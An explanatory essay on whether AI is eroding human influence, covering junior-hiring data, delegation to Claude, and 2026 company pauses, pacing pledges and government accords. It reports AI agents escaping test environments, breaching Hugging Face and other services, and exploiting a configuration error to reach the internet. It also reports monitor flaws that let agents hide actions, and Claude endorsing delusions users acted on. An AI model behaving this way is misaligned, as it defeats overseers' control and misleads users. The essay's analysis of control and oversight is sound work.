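In all of these scenarios, people lose influence because AI has taken over work or decisions that used to depend on them. If this has already begun, company payrolls, business surveys and the things people ask AI to do may show signs of it.

### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, with software developers in the most exposed group and cleaners in the least.

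Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, the gap was 15 per cent.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. In 2022, 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups, and this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal only about 1 per cent of the sample's employment.

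Firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, but those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes the same pattern at 58 companies that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two of them said AI had eliminated a role and put someone out of work. About two thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, while ten had hired more. Anthropic's economists chose these customers for variety, so the proportions may not hold for other firms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff.

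How people use AI also seems to matter for employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell only in the first group. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where working with Claude was more common.

### Remote work, education and the pandemic

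In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming doubts that AI is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. He says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. New employees may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which would make them less attractive to hire. OPB also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

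Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
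| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Remote work explains only a little of the gap in these data. AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, also grew more slowly. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found a much larger role for remote work, but they used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payroll records. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data or from how each team defined a junior worker.

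Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. These possibilities are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

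The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the two groups were already back at their old relative positions.

In the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Some young people may also have found similar work at firms outside the ADP sample.

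The wider job market for graduates has not collapsed either. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of a little over 5 per cent for graduates aged 22 to 27, although the gap between them and older graduates seems to be widening. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence of a general slowdown, but AI could still have made it worse in some offices, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in exposed jobs that need no degree.

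AI is therefore a plausible cause of some of the lost openings, but nobody has shown how many. The payroll study compares occupations, and those exposed to AI differ from the rest in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating a causal effect.

### How many firms use AI

AI can displace few people directly if few firms use it. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. That is too few to explain much of a decline that had already started. The figure is weaker evidence about the later widening of the gap, because adoption has grown. It rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*,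 both from August 2026.

If the 22 per cent of firms employ 22 per cent of workers, they would have to cut almost a quarter of their staff to eliminate 5 per cent of all jobs. The payroll data show no sign of cuts on that scale.

This limit is only approximate. If large firms are more likely to use AI, the firms that use it employ more than 22 per cent of workers, and smaller cuts at those firms would have the same effect. Employees may also use AI without their firm reporting it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers reported using it. A firm can also reduce hiring before it adopts AI if it expects to need fewer people later.

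### What people hand over to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude by how the user and the AI divide the work. It counts two types as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user asks for changes, such as making an email more casual. The other three count as augmentation: working through a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning about a subject.

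The balance between automation and augmentation has moved in both directions. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 per cent, and that automation had overtaken augmentation. The next edition reported that by November augmentation had risen five points to 52 per cent and automation had fallen four points to 45 per cent. In February 2026 augmentation was at 53 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

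These percentages describe Claude's chat service, and people have been moving some of their most automated work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) notes that coding is shifting to the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software. Suppose that 45 per cent of 1,000 chats are automated. If people then add 1,000 sessions with a coding agent, of which 85 per cent are automated, the overall share rises to 65 per cent although nothing has changed in the chats. (The true effect is hard to calculate, partly because coding agents split one job into many small requests. Automation in the developer data actually fell sharply in February.)

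Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people left more to Claude's judgement in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, a product for office work. An AI rated each conversation from one (nothing left to Claude's judgement) to five (an extreme amount), and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of this difference arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task. Writing a blog post, for example, typically took 13 rounds of back and forth with Claude in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

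Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their conversations. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They reported learning as much as everyone else, though people can lose skills without noticing. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third gave a junior colleague a more than 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, so the general public may answer differently.

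A high rate of automation does not necessarily mean that people have given up anything important. Anthropic could count translating a menu as automation, even though the person who asked Claude for the translation still chooses what to eat. Someone else might spend an hour discussing with Claude whether to leave her husband and then do what it suggests, and Anthropic could count that conversation as augmentation.

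### When users defer to AI

In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of case. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is a resident who wants to protect a forest from developers. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring more about economic growth, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

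Researchers who see one conversation usually cannot tell what the user values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or a user left an important personal decision to it. They used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

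Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, but still appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

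Some people acted on what Claude told them. They ended relationships over conspiracy theories it had endorsed, or sent messages it had written and then regretted them, saying "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent that they had acted against their values. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell it.

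In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that trained its models to earn approval could therefore unintentionally teach them to encourage dependence.

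Potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect changes in Claude, in who left ratings, or in how willing people were to confide in it.

Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests how the two problems might be connected. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI. If teams that use AI work faster but their output no longer reflects what their human members value, the economy could drift away from human wishes while most people still have jobs.

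### What would show a loss of influence

None of these studies measures influence itself, and each result could mislead in either direction.

| What researchers counted | It could get worse while people keep their influence | It could look fine while people lose their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | They find other work, and they still vote | People keep their jobs but only approve what AI has decided |
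| Automated conversations | Users hand over translation and formatting | Users discuss every step and then follow the advice |
| Distorted beliefs, values and actions | Bad advice harms some users but leaves institutions under human control | Accurate and honest AI makes most of the decisions |
| Firms that use AI | Many firms use it for small tasks | A few powerful organisations use it for their most important decisions |

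Labour's share of national income would be a better measure of economic influence than employment figures. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 150 while total pay rises from 60 to 66. Workers are 10 per cent richer, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent, about the present level in the United States, to 44 per cent, and businesses have less reason to care what they want. Employment figures might not change. Statisticians already calculate labour's share, but monopolies and trade also affect it.

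Income is a poor measure of who runs the state. To measure that, governments could publish the share of public decisions, such as those on benefits, visas and parole, made without effective human review. A signature alone would not count as effective review, because the reviewer needs time to read the case, access to the evidence, and the authority to overrule the machine.

Suppose an office uses AI to recommend a decision on every benefit claim, and officials overrule 1 per cent of its recommendations. The AI may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking its recommendations carefully. To find out, the office could give a random sample of claims to experienced staff who do not see the recommendations. If they disagree with the AI in 8 per cent of cases, the usual reviewers are probably letting many doubtful decisions through. The experienced staff could be wrong in some of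 those cases, so someone would still have to examine the disagreements.

Finally, people keep more control over a delegated task if they can take it back. An organisation could test this by turning off the AI for a week and recording how much work its staff completed, how many mistakes they made and what it cost. If they could not cope, the organisation could estimate how long it would take to hire and train enough people. Not every lost skill matters in this way. Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It matters more when judges can no longer assess evidence without AI, or engineers can no longer understand the software that controls a power grid.

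Whatever its cause, the fall in junior hiring could eventually make delegation to AI harder to reverse. A firm that hires few 23-year-olds today will have fewer people with 15 years' experience in 2041. Its current experts can still check the AI's work and take over if it fails, but many of them will have retired by then.

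## Attempts to slow or redirect development

The harder it becomes to take work back from AI, the more reason people have to act early if they want to keep their influence. They can try to delay advanced AI, change the order in which technologies arrive so that protections come before dangers, or permanently give up some kind of AI and build something else. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can cause delays but deny that they can change much else. In 2026, AI companies and governments made several attempts at restraint that tested this claim.

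### Building the protections first

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies are developed, a strategy he called differential technological development. People would hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers. In *Superintelligence* he combined this with a conjecture close to determinism, that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide unless research effectively stops. The two ideas are compatible, because a vaccine that arrives five years before an engineered virus saves lives even if the virus was bound to come.

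The strategy does not always favour slower AI. Bostrom thought it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version called defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants money and talent to go to technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air against pandemics, software with mathematically proven security, and tools for checking claims online. He prefers this to a central authority that decides who may build what, because he also fears the power of such an authority.

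The objection from competition is that defence often earns little. A firm that filters the air in its building also protects visitors who pay nothing, and it gets no credit for the outbreaks it prevents. The same AI can also be used for both attack and defence. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, while its AI agents were testing its own defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February but did not publish a new version until OpenAI told them of the danger. The discovery helped defenders because of how OpenAI used it.

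Governments can pay for defences that the market neglects. Drago's example is the moon landings, for which the American government bought technology that had few other customers, including early integrated circuits. Government funding answers the objection about money, but it doesn't stop a rival from speeding up the dangerous technology in the meantime.

In January 2025 Buterin added a proposal for slowing AI development everywhere at once. Industrial-scale AI chips would need weekly digital signatures from three international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold the signatures and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so no country could exempt itself. The scheme would not cover chips already sold without the mechanism or chips made by a country that refused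 to take part.

### Capable tools without autonomous agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants to redirect AI development. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he identified three properties of AI systems: high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system with one or two of them can be a very useful tool, but one with all three can take the place of a person, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building one. He proposed strict legal liability for developers who combine the three, and caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it.

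A fixed cap on training computation would become less restrictive over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after about two years a training run at the cap would achieve what had required about ten times as much computation when the cap was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

Competition seems to defeat any such cap, because whoever ignores the cap gets ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two companies.

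| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, provided that someone could detect the racing and impose the penalty.

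Aguirre replies that nobody would win the race, because the company that finished first could not control what it had built. That lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to, say, 2. A company now does best by slowing down if it trusts its rival to do the same, and will still race if it expects its rival to race. Inspections that build trust could then be enough, without penalties. But the reply works only on people who believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, so a chief executive who thinks her own engineers could control it would still put the payoff at 4.

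In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would treat what people write as data to explain, rather than learning to imitate it as language models do. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

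Customers, however, want AI that carries out tasks. A user could also turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out each answer. Bengio and his colleagues partly answer the commercial objection by offering their system as a guard for other companies' agents, which those companies could then keep selling. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high. The highest chance it allowed would have to be extremely low. If agents took a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be 63 per cent.

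### Companies that stopped work

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the leading American companies are within about two months of each other, so no company may have such a lead for long. The policy change is good evidence for the objection from competition, because Anthropic had made caution part of its public identity.

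Yet within six months both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work, without a large lead or an agreement. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies described their responses in August 2026, OpenAI in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The table below refers to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

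| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July | Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each project | Projects resumed one by one under new controls |
| OpenAI, after July | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training resumed |
| OpenAI, after July | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI started the run |
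| Anthropic, after its own breaches | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic went on releasing new models |
| OpenAI, after a second escape in September | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

OpenAI used the August pause to give safety research priority in its move to more secure computers. It also began to require automatic monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

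OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival that skipped the monitoring and used a fifth more computation would be only about a month ahead. A company can accept that delay even in a close race, although several such safeguards together would use up a two-month lead.

The August measures did not prevent the September escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

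None of these pauses visibly changed the trend. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried it in August. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October, and METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A company that doubles its speed but stops for two weeks in every 13 still advances about 1.7 times as fast as it used to.

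### Employees and chief executives

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324 and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

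The statement asked for the means to slow down later, on the grounds that no company or country can do so alone. It did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI supported it in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI expects the world to need such pacing "at some point in the future", but this commits nobody to a date or a limit.

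The employees also have some power. Drago argues that AI companies are short of talent more than money, and mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which reportedly then raised it by half a billion. If enough researchers like that refused to work on something, it would be hard to build. But their power depends on companies needing them, and it will shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

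In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because of the growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently capable misaligned agents could take over networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

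The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
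3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei proposed slowing the development of advanced AI without halting training. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He also insists that the delay must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting the sale of advanced chips to China.

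Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops the Grok models, also backed Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release protects people from misuse of the model, but not from a model that escapes from a laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or one that the company uses to build its successor.

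Others questioned whether companies should decide the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse, and denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. But it points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, that could protect their position. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it applies less to the first step, which exposes a company to outside criticism without restraining its rivals.

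The first step is the only one that companies had clearly begun by December 2026. METR's evaluators started work inside Anthropic in October. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had voluntarily done towards them. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

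He also described how competition can spread good practice. He asks Anthropic's new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this method works but sees a serious drawback, because Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have such influence, and this encourages others to race as well. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators fits both accounts, since companies copied a practice that requires little of them and nobody offered to match a limit on training.

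### Agreements between governments and companies

President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto Romero quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and keep an American monopoly.

On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, sets up an internal team to check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor and has an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord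 "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates. By the end of December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place, and will aim to have the board committees meet. These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord still sets no limit on the speed of development, and a company whose auditor found serious faults could legally carry on.

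Other parts of the government could be tougher. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws apply to these companies. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027.

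The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that one uses the term "super intelligence" and the other "AI". The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Before the next meeting, in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

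Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend an existing principle to other weapons. Neither account explains how one country could check on the other.

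At a summit of Pacific countries the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The dispute over American limits on chip exports also continued, although the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their agreement covers who gives orders in war and how to avoid misunderstandings, but leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can.

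### How far these events changed the course of AI

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a leading company can delay some of its work for days or weeks without losing its position, so they do not support the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. But the pauses followed embarrassing security failures, which give a company commercial and legal reasons to stop. Pausing to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared would be a harder test of restraint, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do that.

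OpenAI also isolated its research computers and extended its monitoring before it resumed training, and evaluators entered Anthropic before any law required it. Without the incidents, these steps might have come later or not at all. It is hard to say whether they narrowed the overall gap between protections and capabilities, since the models kept improving while the protections were being built.

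No company or government gave up a kind of AI that it could and wanted to build, and the agents that Aguirre and Bengio warn about are now ordinary products. Six months is too short to rule out such a decision. Sweden, for example, worked towards nuclear weapons for about two decades before abandoning the effort. An agreement that made a leading developer cancel a profitable model, and held while its rivals were catching up, would be much better evidence against determinism than anything that happened in 2026.

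### What the public says it wants

Voters could press for more than companies and governments have agreed to. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities for their government. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

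The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in September and October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. In October the institute also published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

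The institute campaigns for restraint. Its figure of 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would, so it is better evidence of support for delay than for a permanent ban. Gallup's question mentioned only safety and speed, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had also mentioned Chinese competition or new medicines.

Concern also varies between countries. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed the same year, the median share who were more concerned was 34 per cent. China was not among them, so the results don't show whether its government faces similar pressure.

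### Whether to limit AI research by AI

People who favour some restraint disagree most sharply about AI that helps to develop AI. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Aguirre told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". It also cites John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who pointed out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The two statements are compatible, since Thickstun describes how the practice began and Aguirre objects to where it is heading.

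In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed, as a red line, that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) supports the idea but warns that nobody has clear criteria for meaningful approval. It recommends that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested even as AI takes over the work, and that they be able to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computers. It also recommends that they tell their governments about catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft.

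Dean Ball would legally require humans to control AI development but let developers use AI as an input. In Hyperdimensional, he supports embedded evaluators, audits and incident disclosure. His main argument against a wider ban is that safety work needs the same tools. Companies use AI to monitor other AI systems, find weaknesses in their own security and study how models work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. A ban could exempt safety research, but Ball notes that research on understanding and aligning models can also make them more capable, so officials would have trouble distinguishing safety research from capabilities research.

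Ball's proposal is weakest on speed. He expects that AI under human direction could, within about a year, bring faster progress than any so far, and that this could make the most advanced systems considerably more dangerous. Supporters of pacing doubt that people can control a process that moves faster than they can follow. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, who teaches technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

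The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, favours limiting risk directly. Its post *How to pace the US frontier* describes a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, so such a limit would have to be strict. Nobody can measure the risk to within a percentage point, and the AI Futures Project admits that the system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

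Assessors would also have to recognise when a company was using AI for AI research. A request to fix a bug may look the same whether the program runs a shopping website or trains a new model. Limits on computing power would be easier to check but would also hold back harmless work.

Cao's measure could be used in another kind of rule, one that ties speed to oversight. A regulator could let a company hand more research to AI only while its engineers caught planted faults within a fixed time. If they took longer, the company would have to slow down until they could keep up. Ball could accept this as a test of real control, and supporters of pacing would get a limit on speed. But companies would still have a reason to evade the rule unless their rivals had to obey it too.
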